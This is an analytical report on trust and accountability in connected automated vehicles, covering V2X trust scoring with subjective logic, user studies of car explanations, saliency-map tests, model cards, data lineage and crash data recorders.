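Senders sign V2X messages cryptographically. A valid signature shows that the message came from a device with the right key and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that its content is true. A roadside camera may have mistaken a poster for a cyclist, or an attacker may control the sending device. *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the industry association 5GAA, identifies the open question as how much a vehicle can trust the content of external data.

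Simple plausibility checks catch crude errors. *Establishing safety and trust in the V2X ecosystem*, from the software company msg, gives the examples of rejecting a reported speed above 400 km/h or a 90° turn within milliseconds, and comparing the reported position with a detailed map. A false report of a cyclist riding at an ordinary speed on a side road would pass all of these checks.

*CATS* (2025) adds a reputation system. Vehicles rate the reliability of others nearby and send the ratings to a central authority, which can bar a vehicle that shares inaccurate data, whether because of a faulty sensor or an attack. In any such system, if only one vehicle can see an object behind a van, others may rate its correct report as false unless the ratings allow for blocked views.

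CONNECT, a three-year EU project that started in September 2022, tried to let vehicles calculate trust from evidence as they drive. CORDIS's *Continuous and Efficient Cooperative Trust Management for Resilient CCAM* describes two phases. At the design stage, engineers identify likely attacks, choose which evidence to monitor and set a required level of trust. On the road, the software collects the evidence, calculates a level of trust from it and compares that with the required level. The evidence includes hardware-protected proof that a device's software is intact (attestation) and alerts from programs that look for misbehaviour.

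The framework, which Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues (2024) introduced, uses subjective logic. This kind of logic treats an opinion about a claim, such as "the report of a cyclist is correct", as three numbers that add up to 1:

- belief b, the support for the claim
- disbelief d, the support against it
- uncertainty u, what remains open because evidence is scarce.

One common way to calculate them starts from r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against:

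b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

With no evidence, the uncertainty u is 1. The software calculates a single probability by adding part of the uncertainty to the belief b (P = b + a · u), where a is the probability it would assume without evidence.

Suppose an oncoming car with its own view of the side road also reports the cyclist. The standard rule for combining independent opinions is

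b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂), u = u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂),

and d follows the same pattern as b. The evidence counts in this example are invented.

| Report | For | Against | b | d | u | P, if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside unit | 6 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Oncoming car | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Combined | 8 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The combined belief is (0.60 · 0.50 + 0.50 · 0.20)/(0.20 + 0.50 − 0.10) = 0.67, the same value the formula gives for eight pieces of evidence for and two against. The oncoming car's report alone has the same probability as the combination, 0.75, but half of its opinion is uncertainty. An ordinary confidence score would not show this difference in uncertainty.

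The rule fails if the reports are not independent. If the oncoming car had no view of its own and only repeated the roadside unit's message, the software might count the same evidence twice. It would then have twelve pieces of evidence for and four against, and uncertainty would fall from 0.20 to 0.11 without any new evidence. The project summary in the CCAM Partnership's *CONNECT* reports that the trial on detecting slow-moving traffic showed that careful design is needed to avoid double counting.

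How much trust a car should require in a message depends on what it will do with it. Under a hypothetical policy, the car might slow gently at a belief of 0.5 and brake hard only at 0.7, so the combined report would lead to gentle braking. A high threshold protects the driver behind from needless emergency stops and makes it harder for an attacker to halt traffic with false messages, but it also means ignoring some real cyclists. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, describes an intersection scenario from CONNECT in which the application uses only trusted data on other vehicles' movements. For a hidden cyclist, a graded response seems better than discarding every message below one threshold, because slowing down does little harm if the report is false.

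*Vehicle-to-Everything Trust* (2025) tested the framework against attacks. According to the abstract published with its code, *go-taf*, using several security mechanisms as evidence reduced crashes by 86% compared with using one. This is encouraging, but a framework can stop attacks by rejecting too many messages, so a carmaker would also need to know how often it rejects true warnings.

The method is more useful for explanation than a neural network's confidence score because an engineer can list the evidence behind each opinion and see which item changed it. But the numbers depend on what the designers chose to count as evidence and how heavily they weighted it. The opinion explains why the car accepted the message, but it does not establish that there was a cyclist.

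### Showing a road authority what automated vehicles will do

Traffic managers also send messages to vehicles, and they need to know how whole fleets will respond. To study this, AITHENA built a simulation in VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator. It covers about 10 kilometres of road and 16 junctions in the Dutch town of Heemstede. The researchers used real traffic data and varied the amount of traffic, the share of automated vehicles (from 0% to 100%) and the vehicles' driving style (cautious, normal or aggressive). In some runs, a broken-down vehicle blocked a lane.

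"Trust" means something different here than it does in CONNECT. In the preliminary test that Aranjuelo and colleagues describe, a vehicle "with trust" follows the traffic manager's advice and overtakes the obstacle across a solid line. One "without trust" stops for 10 seconds until a backup, such as a remote operator, takes over. Wijbenga and colleagues summarise the results from Heemstede, which cover 156 combinations of conditions.

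| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| No breakdown | Cautious vehicles caused the most delay and emissions, aggressive ones were the most efficient |
| Breakdown in light traffic | Trust could reduce delays, and cautious driving could reduce safety |
| Breakdown in heavy traffic | All automated vehicles made traffic worse, cautious ones most, and trust no longer helped |

If vehicles without trust have to wait 10 seconds, that setting alone produces part of the benefit of trust in light traffic. It is more informative that the benefit disappears in heavy traffic, because advice to overtake is useless when the road is already full. Wijbenga and colleagues warn that the results apply only to this network and these settings, and that their main aim was to test whether the method works.

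AITHENA's *Use Case 4* set out to understand how the behaviour of the vehicles' AI affects the performance of the road network. In the simulation, a road authority can change the following distance, keep everything else the same and see what happens to delays. But the simulated vehicles follow VISSIM's models of cruise control and lane changing, not a carmaker's neural network, so the authority doesn't learn whether real cars are cautious or aggressive, or why. Wijbenga and colleagues therefore recommend requiring companies to share parameters such as acceleration, following distance and lane-change behaviour. An end-to-end neural network may contain no such settings, in which case the company would have to measure these values from how its cars drive.

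### Sender, network or receiver

If a false roadside report makes a car brake hard when nobody is there, and the driver behind hits it, a trust rating alone doesn't settle who is accountable for the crash. A reasonable starting point is to ask each party about what it controlled.

| Party | Possible error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sender (operator of the roadside unit) | False detection, wrong clock, poor maintenance or security | Raw camera footage, sent message, software version, clock and repair records |
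| Network operator | Delay or loss | Transmission logs with synchronised times |
| Receiver (carmaker) | Wrong fusion, too much trust, excessive braking | Received message, trust evidence, fused objects, planned path |

Comparing the message as sent with the message as received helps locate the source of an error. If the signature is valid and the content was already false when the roadside unit sent it, the network did not introduce the error, though it may have delivered the message late. If the car and the roadside unit communicated directly by radio, there may be no network operator to question.

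A missing warning is harder to investigate than a false one. If the car had hit the cyclist, its log might contain no trace of a warning that never arrived. The roadside unit's log could show whether it tried to send the warning, and the logs of other cars nearby could show whether they received it. Without those logs, an investigator couldn't tell a failed transmitter from a blocked signal or a fault in the car's receiver.

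Trust systems add further parties. In CONNECT's intersection scenario, a server at the edge of the network rates the senders, and the car relies on both that rating and its own checks. If the server gave a faulty sender a good rating, the server's operator should have to explain why. In *CATS*, the central authority can bar a vehicle, which resembles the consequences in Bovens's scheme. For this to count as accountability in his sense, the authority would also have to hear from the vehicle's operator, who might show that the disputed object was real but hidden from everyone else.

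Privacy protection can make the sender of a message harder to identify. CONNECT's software includes a form of attestation that lets a device prove it is intact without revealing unnecessary information, and according to CORDIS, vehicles generalise their trust evidence before sending it. An investigator might therefore learn that the sender's software was intact, but not whose car it was. This anonymity protects drivers from being tracked, so it would make sense to let an authority identify the sender only after a serious incident. Anonymity is much less important for a fixed roadside unit that a city operates.

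More than one party can be at fault. The operator may have neglected the camera, and the carmaker may have allowed one unconfirmed report to trigger emergency braking. The carmaker must still answer for its part even though the message was false, because it chose the required level of trust before the car went on sale. It should be able to produce the tests on which it based that choice.

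## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

If the car in the van scene truthfully displays "Roadside camera reports a cyclist behind the van" as it brakes, the passenger may understand the braking but feel no calmer, or may start to trust the car too much. An explanation can improve one outcome and worsen another, so it matters which one researchers measure.

| Outcome | A test in the van scene |
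|---|---|
| Understanding | Can the passenger predict whether the car would have braked without the message? |
| Stated trust | How highly does the passenger rate the car on a scale from 0 to 10? |
| Calibrated trust | Does the passenger rely on the car when it is reliable and doubt it when it is not? |
| Better action | Does a driver take over in time, or does an engineer find the fault with the van's door? |

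Stated trust is the easiest to measure because it takes only a questionnaire, but more trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. For example, a driver might supervise a Level 2 car in 100 difficult situations, of which the car handles 80 properly and 20 badly. The driver chooses well by relying on the car in those 80 situations and taking over in the other 20.

| Explanation | Relies on the car when it is right | Relies on the car when it is wrong | Good choices |
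|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 56 |
| Reassuring | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| Informative | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 |

The reassuring explanation raises reliance from 60 situations to 90, while the informative one raises it to 76, so the reassuring one would probably do better on a trust questionnaire. It also leads to more good choices than no explanation, because the car is usually right. But the driver now lets the car make 18 mistakes instead of 12.

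Explanations don't reliably increase even people's stated trust. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of studies that compared explanations with no explanation or with randomly generated ones. Only about half of them found a positive effect on trust.

### Telling a driver what the car is doing, or why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, measured how people drove as well as how they felt. They had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. The students drove themselves, but the car braked automatically when, for example, debris or a jaywalker appeared. One group heard no message. For the others, a voice announced the braking about a second ahead in one of three ways:

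- what the car was doing, which the researchers call "how" ("Car is braking")
- the reason, or "why" ("Obstacle ahead")
- both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Among students who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing the reason made no difference to how often they ran over the edge. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" gives drivers the impression that the car has taken charge, so they steer less carefully. Drivers who heard a reason also accepted the system more readily, with an average acceptance score of 24.32, compared with 21.35 for those who did not.

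According to Koo and colleagues, the combined message also made drivers feel worst, probably because they had too much to process at once. The published result is doubtful because the combined message scored 15.57 for feelings and the groups without a "how" message scored 11.75, yet the paper describes higher scores as more positive. Either the figures or the description of the scale must be wrong.

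The steering result needs repeating too. It was the only significant difference among six safety measures, which included collisions and missed stop signs. It passed a threshold that a single measure would pass by chance one time in 100. With six unrelated measures and no real effects, at least one would pass about 6% of the time. The students in Koo and colleagues' study were all under 30, and Nissan supported the research.

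If the effect is real, it matters most in cars where the driver shares the driving with the automated system. Manufacturers should avoid having these cars announce an action without giving the reason. The passenger in the van scene does not steer, so the result is a poor guide to what a driverless car should tell its passengers.

Timing may matter as much as wording. In DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan reports that explanations increased trust only when the car gave them before it acted. A car can easily do this for a detour or a gradual slowdown, but in an emergency it has to brake first, because at 40 km/h it travels 11 metres in one second. An explanation after braking may do little for trust, but the passenger can still learn from it why the car braked.

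### Good driving with a wrong explanation

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how people react when a car drives well but explains its actions incorrectly. They showed simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds online to 232 people in the United States, whose average age was 23.6. Each person saw nine scenarios in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second version gave a cyclist as the reason. The third did the same and also said that the car was merging right.

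| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

A wrong reason lowered people's opinion of the driving even though the driving had not changed. When an explanation gave the wrong action, confidence fell 0.45 points further if that action would have caused a crash than if the mistake was harmless. People were also less willing to rely on the car in scenarios they considered dangerous, but more willing in those they considered difficult to drive.

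The loss of confidence in the driving may be reasonable, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. If a car announces a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, its perception module may have misidentified the pedestrian, and a similar error could later affect the driving. But the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving if a separate program wrote the sentence. Passengers can't tell which is the case, so a manufacturer that adds an unreliable text generator to a good car may make people distrust the car for no good reason.

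Every version of the experiment included an explanation, so it shows that wrong explanations are worse than accurate ones, but not that accurate ones are better than none. Participants saw each drive three times, which probably made the errors easier to notice. Because the car always drove properly, the experiment could not test whether explanations help people recognise bad driving. Kaufman and colleagues removed three scenarios in which they found faults such as speeding. This kept driving faults from affecting the comparison, but similar scenarios would be a good starting point for a study of calibrated trust.

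In the van scene, the passenger can't see the side road, so a false report of a cyclist would be as convincing as a true one. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts tended to overlook wrong explanations and believe the system. They also cite some experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. A wrong explanation can thus reduce trust in a car that drives well if people notice the error, or increase trust in a car that drives badly if they don't.

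Ratings of videos are also a weak guide to what people would do on the road. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 206 licensed drivers considered highway and suburban scenarios with an interface that gave them either a lot of information or a little. They chose an action, such as watching the road for people or animals, before rating their confidence, comfort and trust. Choosing an action is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the drivers made their choices at a computer, where they faced no danger.

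### What people say they want to know

AITHENA surveyed the public online in 2023. FIA Region I's *Invitation to participate in AITHENA survey on autonomous mobility* (2023) asked for volunteers to answer anonymously in any of ten languages, and the project's partners also shared the survey. AITHENA received about 450 responses, including incomplete ones, and later reported 340 valid responses for a statistical analysis. Respondents were mainly urban, young or middle-aged, and university-educated, and some developed self-driving vehicles, so they don't represent the European public.

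The survey had separate questions for car occupants, bus passengers, and pedestrians and cyclists. When asked to answer as a pedestrian or cyclist, 30% of respondents considered it extremely important to know how nearby self-driving vehicles make decisions. AITHENA ranks this ahead of knowing when a human driver takes control or that such a vehicle is nearby. Wijbenga and colleagues report that respondents also put strong emphasis on what the sensors detect and how confident the vehicle is. None of the three questions about information offered confidence as an option, so the evidence for the emphasis on confidence is unclear.

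People can ask for information in a survey without having to pay attention to it, and many of these respondents wanted to do other things during the journey. Of the 340, 64% would like to read in a self-driving vehicle, 57% to work on a computer or tablet, and 41% to sleep. A sleeping passenger won't see an explanation on a screen and may not want to hear one. Sleeping is also hard to reconcile with the survey's definition of a self-driving vehicle, which requires occupants to be ready to take over on request.

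When respondents picked the three factors most likely to discourage them from riding, 71% chose equipment or system failure, 52% cyberattacks and 51% legal liability after a crash. Unexplained behaviour was not on the list, so the survey can't show how much it matters by comparison. But explaining the car's actions to passengers would not prevent a sensor failure or a cyberattack.

The respondents were most interested in public transport. About 58% were very or extremely interested in automated buses or shuttles with fixed routes, compared with 21% for owning a self-driving vehicle. AITHENA notes that its methods for explaining pedestrian detection suit cars and shuttles better than larger public vehicles, where passengers don't interact with the vehicle. A bus company would also have to decide whether all the passengers need to know why the bus braked.

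People in smaller studies wanted similar things. Nearly all 41 participants in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) lacked trust in automated vehicles. They wanted to know what the vehicle perceives, what it will do and why, and when they could rely on it. Telling them when they could rely on it requires explaining the vehicle's limits as well as its actions. In *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people believed explanations would improve their trust. But people can be wrong about how they would react, and Kaufman's participants were only moderately comfortable relying on the car even when the explanations were accurate.

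AI4CCAM studied acceptance among people outside the vehicle. According to the CCAM Partnership's summary, the project ran three virtual-reality experiments on how pedestrians and cyclists react to approaching automated vehicles. Virtual reality lets researchers observe whether people step into the road without putting them in danger. The summary includes no acceptance figures and no results on whether explanations changed anyone's behaviour.

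### Whether saliency maps help people find errors

Engineers and auditors need explanations that help them predict where a model will fail and find out why, whether or not those explanations reassure them. Wijbenga and colleagues describe an interface that makes explanations readable as a critical tool for both groups, and recommend logging explanations for use after incidents.

Kares and colleagues tested whether people can predict a model's mistakes from saliency maps. They recruited graduates in information or communication technology and analysed results from 166 of them. Each person worked with one kind of map:

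- Grad-CAM, which colours broad regions
- guided backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges
- LIME, which marks separate sections of the picture.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one type of object, each with its map. They estimated how often an image classifier recognised that type, then predicted whether it would classify each of six more photographs correctly. Kares and colleagues also scored the maps on seven mathematical measures.

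| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions | Best score on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 of 7 measures |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 of 7 measures |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 of 7 measures |

Trust and satisfaction, measured by questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups. The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. It also made better predictions for single photographs than the guided backpropagation group, but that difference could be due to chance. Guided backpropagation, however, did best on most of the mathematical measures.

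Deletion, one of the seven measures, hides the pixels that a map ranks highest, much like the positive perturbation test on the Aachen detector. Guided backpropagation scored best on it, with 0.069 against 0.127 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). A map can therefore score better than another on such a test and still be less useful to people.

The measures had some value. In the guided backpropagation and LIME groups, people made better estimates for types of object whose maps had better deletion scores. But in two groups, people also made better estimates for types of object whose maps changed more when the picture changed slightly, although researchers usually regard such instability as a flaw. These comparisons cover only 12 types of object, and the analysis did not account for some types being harder to judge than others.

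A larger problem is that nobody worked without a map, so the study can't show whether any of the maps helped. If the classifier got 70% of the photographs right, someone who always predicted a correct classification would be wrong 30% of the time, which is better than any of the groups did. Kares and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for one of three classifiers but not for the other two.

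The results are also hard to apply to engineers who work on automated driving. The participants judged everyday photographs, and about half had no experience with saliency maps. An engineer who has worked on a detector for years may get more out of a map, or may need it less. The engineer can also change the input and run the detector again, which these participants couldn't do.

The test of OCTET's counterfactual pictures came closer to an engineer's job because participants had to notice a planted fault. A comparison group without the pictures did worse. This is better evidence for counterfactuals than Kares and colleagues offer for saliency maps, although the groups were small and the task was simple.

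A carmaker could run a fairly small experiment to test whether its own explanation tools help its engineers. It could plant the van-door fault in some copies of a detector and leave others intact, then give half the engineers saliency maps and the other half only their usual logs and test scenes. If the maps help, the engineers who have them should find the fault sooner without reporting faults in the intact copies. An auditor would learn more from this result than from a survey in which engineers call the maps helpful.

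### Does a car that drives like a person need to explain itself?

Wijbenga and colleagues suggest that human-like driving may need no explanation, treating explanations as a way to address behaviour that seems odd. The opposing view is that people who entrust their safety to a machine are owed an explanation of its behaviour, whether or not it makes them calmer or safer.

Some of the evidence supports Wijbenga and colleagues. Participants in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* said that repeated good experiences would build their trust, as one would expect if a vehicle's driving matters more than its explanations. The unease reported in *What's Happening* was strongest when a vehicle did something unexpected. Each unnecessary explanation also adds a chance of the kind of mistake that lowered confidence in Kaufman's experiment.

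But driving that looks human can still have a bad cause, such as misleading cues that a network learned by imitation. Wijbenga and colleagues themselves note that people disagree about how a car should behave, so a manoeuvre that seems natural to the developers may alarm an older passenger. Most taxi drivers don't explain every turn, but a passenger can ask for an explanation.

User studies can't refute the second view, because it doesn't depend on whether explanations have good effects. The surveys lend it some support, since many people say they want to know how vehicles decide, but wanting an explanation doesn't show that one is owed. The studies are more useful for deciding how to meet the obligation, if there is one. Constant commentary would be a poor way to meet it, since many people hope to read or sleep during the trip.

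It seems best for the car to stay quiet during ordinary driving, give a short reason when it does something passengers can't account for, and answer when they ask. In the van scene, that means braking at once and then displaying the source of the warning. The passengers' questions would also be useful to the manufacturer. If many ask why the car slowed down at the same junction, its driving there is harder to understand than the developers thought.

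## Documents and recorders that make accountability possible

An explanation on a passenger's screen disappears when the trip ends. An investigator may ask about the car's braking months later, and a court may ask years later, so both depend on what the developers documented before the car went on sale and what the car recorded on the road.

### What goes on a model card

A model card is a short, structured document that states what a model is for, how its developers made it, how well it performs and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2018. As part of AITHENA, Cañas, Nieto and colleagues adapted the format to vehicles by comparing its entries with the Joint Research Centre's criteria (*A Methodology to Enhance Transparency for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Cooperative, Connected, and Automated Mobility*, 2024).

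The table lists the six sections that Wijbenga and colleagues describe, with entries from a card published in *LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (Beemelmanns, 2025). The card documents VoxelNeXt, a LiDAR detector at ika, the automotive engineering institute of RWTH Aachen University. VoxelNeXt is a convolutional network, not the transformer that the Aachen researchers used for their saliency maps.

| Section | What it asks for | Entries for the Aachen detector |
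|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Authors, contact details, summary, licence | One author with an email address; version V0.136; open source |
| Model details | Architecture, inputs, outputs, data | LiDAR points in, boxes and classes out; own labelled data, split 70/20/10 for training, validation and testing |
| Intended use | Scenarios, users, limitations | Mixed traffic in cities and on highways; use an Ouster-128 LiDAR or similar and don't move it |
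| Evaluation and performance | Measures and results | Average precision of 84.57 |
| Ethical considerations | Fairness, privacy, accountability | Not tested for fairness; dataset private; no explanation method; auditing "n/a" |
| Usage and risks | Instructions, technical and legal limits | May fail in snow, rain or fog, and on small objects or unusual vehicles |

The card also gives the result for each class. Average precision is the detector's precision averaged over 40 levels of recall, so it falls when the detector reports objects that aren't there or misses real ones.

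| Class | Objects in the test set | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 3,218 | 96.53 |
| Pedestrian | 1,720 | 96.09 |
| Truck | 937 | 99.50 |
| Trailer | 225 | 82.00 |
| Two-wheeler | 56 | 48.75 |

The last row, for two-wheelers, is the most relevant to the cyclist in the van scene. The overall figure of 84.57 is the plain average of the five classes. Weighting it by the number of objects would raise it to about 96 and almost hide the weakness with two-wheelers. The two-wheeler score of 48.75 is uncertain because it is based on 56 examples. A simple success rate of 49% from that many cases would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

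The card nevertheless lists two-wheelers among the objects the detector can find to support collision avoidance, and its entry for interpreting the results is "n/a". An auditor would have good reason to ask about both, which is a reason to publish such cards even when they are incomplete.

The card's entry on explainability says that the project will add a method, but the card is dated about six weeks before AITHENA ended. The entry suggests perturbation tests or attention maps, but this model is a convolutional network and has no transformer attention weights to map.

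The 2024 template covers much more than the Aachen card, with entries for the intended automation level, the operational design domain, the fallback plan, the handling of low confidence, monitoring after deployment and incident reporting. A research prototype can do without most of these, but an investigator examining a car on sale would look for them first.

A later card in *LiDAR-Camera 3D Object Detection* (Beemelmanns, 2026) covers CMT, the transformer behind the saliency maps. The score for bicycles is again well below that for cars, at 0.606 against 0.880, though the two cards use different datasets and scoring rules. The explainability entry now describes the attention maps, and the auditing entry sets out what EU law requires but names no completed audit.

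The dashboard screen that Beemelmanns and colleagues built into their research vehicle displays such cards. A card is useful as evidence only if it matches the installed version, but the CMT card shows results for the version with cameras, while the vehicle uses the LiDAR-only version. Someone reading the card in the car could easily mistake its scores for those of the running software.

Aranjuelo and colleagues admit that authors and developers fill in the cards about their own models, often in technical language, and that company policies on intellectual property can restrict what they disclose. Cañas and colleagues call intellectual property and security concerns the main drawback for developers, and would withhold information that could help an attacker. They also warn that a card only describes a system and gives no assurance that it is trustworthy.

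Cards that companies write about their own systems are still useful, because others can ask a company to defend what it has put in writing. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information from an auditor than from the public. Cañas and colleagues treat users, auditors and developers as separate audiences, so a manufacturer could publish a short card and show the auditor the full one in confidence. It is uncertain whether manufacturers will do either, and AITHENA itself named wider industrial adoption as a remaining challenge in November 2025.

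### From the car back to the training data

A data card documents a dataset's origin, processing, limitations and ethical problems, much as a model card documents a model. Cañas and colleagues recommend a generic data card instead of designing one for CCAM. They argue that data for a CCAM system will naturally fit CCAM, and that other people may have collected the data for another purpose.

The second point seems to support a specialised card more than it undermines one. A dataset collected for another purpose may lack roadside cameras, left-hand traffic or vans with open doors, and a generic form may have no field for them. The project later published two data cards anyway, one from ika and one from Siemens. AITHENA's *Data and Model Cards* offers both for download, along with the model cards and a template.

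The third document, the MLOps card, covers machine learning operations (MLOps), the process of building a model and keeping it running. The card is a diagram with four stages (data collection, training, testing and deployment), and the developer enters the tool or method used for each task. Arrows show whether the team went through the stages once or repeatedly. An auditor could see, for example, that a team retrains its detector every month but has no tool for monitoring it after release.

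These cards describe a model at one moment, whereas an investigator needs to trace a particular car's software. That requires data lineage, an unbroken record of which data went into which model. AITHENA's *ML DevOps tools for data governance and provenance* describes ClearML, a program for keeping track of dataset versions, and FiftyOne, which helps developers inspect and select data. If the van's door caused the braking, an engineer could work backwards:

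1. Read the software version from the car's log.
2. Look up which trained model that version contained.
3. Find the training run that produced the model, with its settings and code.
4. Find the exact version of the dataset used in that run.
5. Search it for vans with open doors, and check how people labelled them.

If the engineer finds four such vans, one labelled "barrier", the manufacturer has a likely cause and can check which other models were trained on the same data. Without the record, the engineer might not find the bad label, because later changes to the dataset may have removed it.

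Wijbenga and colleagues want companies to store and version the data behind commercial systems and give authorities access to it. This can conflict with privacy. If a cyclist has her footage deleted, nobody can rebuild the old dataset exactly, but the company can at least note that it removed a recording and when.

### Who is responsible for what

Lineage can lead to a bad label without showing whose job it was to check labels. For this, Wijbenga and colleagues refer to a RACI matrix, a common management tool that gives each party one of four roles in a task:

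- Responsible (R): does the work.
- Accountable (A): answers for the result. Each task normally has only one.
- Consulted (C): gives advice before the decision.
- Informed (I): hears about it afterwards.

They list developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators as the parties to consider, but don't give a completed matrix. A matrix for the van scene might look like this, with the carmaker as integrator and the city as operator of the roadside unit.

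| Task | Developer | Carmaker | City | Maintenance firm | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the labels in the training data | R | A | – | – | – |
| Decide how far to trust roadside reports | C | A, R | C | – | I |
| Keep the roadside unit's clock correct | – | I | A | R | – |
| Save the car's data after a crash | C | A, R | I | – | I |

The matrix helps with the problem of many hands because each task has one accountable party (A). If the clock was wrong, the city can't simply blame the maintenance firm. Filling in the matrix can also reveal a task that nobody has taken on.

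However, "accountable" means less here than it does for Bovens. The parties write the matrix themselves, and it gives no outsider the power to question them or impose consequences. The matrix binds separate organisations only if they include it in their contracts.

### Two recorders for two kinds of question

Many cars already carry an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. UN Regulation 160 specifies what data it must record. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping, requires a second device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD logs when the lane-keeping system was driving and what happened to it.

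| | Event data recorder | Data storage system for automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a recording | A crash that changes the car's speed by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or that fires an airbag | Switching the system on or off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, serious failures, detected collisions |
| What it records | Speed, braking, accelerator, steering, seat belts, airbags, force of the impact | Type of event, reason, date, time to the second, software version |
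| For how long | About 5 seconds before the impact and a fraction of a second after | Until newer entries overwrite it; a note in the regulation mentions 2,500 entries, or about six months of use |
| Who can read it | In the EU, national authorities, for accident research and without data that identify the car or its owner | Whoever national law allows, through a standard interface |

National law can also set the storage period. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, data on who was driving must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash.

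Regulation 157 would not apply to the car in the van scene because it is a Level 4 vehicle. But suppose the car had both recorders and the driver behind ran into it.

| Question | Event data recorder | Data storage system |
|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going, and was it braking? | Yes | No |
| Was the automated system driving? | No | Yes |
| When did the emergency braking start? | Roughly, counted back from the impact | To the second, by the clock |
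| Did the roadside message arrive? | No | No |
| Did the software have a cyclist on its object list? | No | No |
| Did it mistake the van's door for a barrier? | No | No |

Together, the two devices would show that the automated system braked hard at a certain time and speed, but not why, so an investigator could not tell whether the braking was a good decision or a dangerous fault.

If the driver behind stopped in time, the event data recorder would save nothing. It might also save nothing if the car hit the cyclist, because the designers of these recorders were mainly interested in what happens to people inside cars. When an 1,800 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together, it slows by only about 2 km/h, far below the 8 km/h threshold. The crash would not trigger a recording unless an airbag fired or the car had a bonnet that lifts to protect pedestrians.

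The International Telecommunication Union's Molly problem, in which an empty car hits a girl and there are no witnesses, approaches the matter from the other side. The organisation's experts on automated driving asked what the software should be able to recall:

- whether it was aware of the collision, and when and where it happened
- whether and when it detected Molly, and whether it recognised her as a human
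- whether and when it detected the risk of a collision
- what it did to avoid the collision, and when.

They also wanted the same information about near misses. A data storage system like the one in Regulation 157 could provide part of the answer to the first question and might record an emergency manoeuvre. Neither recorder records whether the software recognised a human.

### Logging uncertainty and explanations

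In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states, as an aircraft's flight recorder does. They argued that this record is essential for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident. Flight recorders work well because independent investigators have the right to read them and publish their findings, so autonomous systems would need such investigators as well as recorders.

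Wijbenga and colleagues similarly propose that safety-critical perception systems log uncertainty and explanation data, such as confidence values and saliency maps, for use after incidents. They also want open formats, so that an authority could examine different suppliers' cars with the same tools. They summarise this as "Log what the AI 'thought'", which overstates what the logs can reveal, since attention weights may not show what caused a detection.

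The storage needed depends on what the car keeps. The estimates below assume a model the size of the Aachen LiDAR-camera detector, which has 56,400 tokens, six layers and eight heads. They also assume 10 scans per second, 50 detected objects and 900 object queries.

| What the car saves | Per scan | Per minute | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, confidence and variances (20 numbers of 4 bytes per object) | 4 kB | 2.4 MB | 144 MB |
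| One attention map for the whole scene (1 byte per token) | 56 kB | 34 MB | 2 GB |
| Sensor data (six images of 200 kB and 1 MB of LiDAR points) | 2.2 MB | 1.3 GB | 79 GB |
| A separate attention map for each object | 2.8 MB | 1.7 GB | 102 GB |
| All attention weights before averaging (2 bytes each) | 4.9 GB | 2.9 TB | 175 TB |

Storing all the weights is not feasible, but the data in the first two rows are small enough to save for every trip. The separate maps are not worth storing because they take more space than the sensor data, and an engineer can recompute them from the sensor data with the exact software. The sensor data also allow slower tests such as D-RISE, and they are the only row that would help an engineer investigate a case where the detector missed a pedestrian. Compressed images differ slightly from what the network received, so the engineer would first have to check that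 the replay produces the same detections.

A sensible design might save the boxes and scene maps continuously, and the sensor data only for the minute around a trigger. Hard braking should count as a trigger, as well as collisions, or the car would save no sensor data from the original van scene. Ten triggers a day would need about 13 GB. The car would also need to save the V2X messages it received, which take up very little space.

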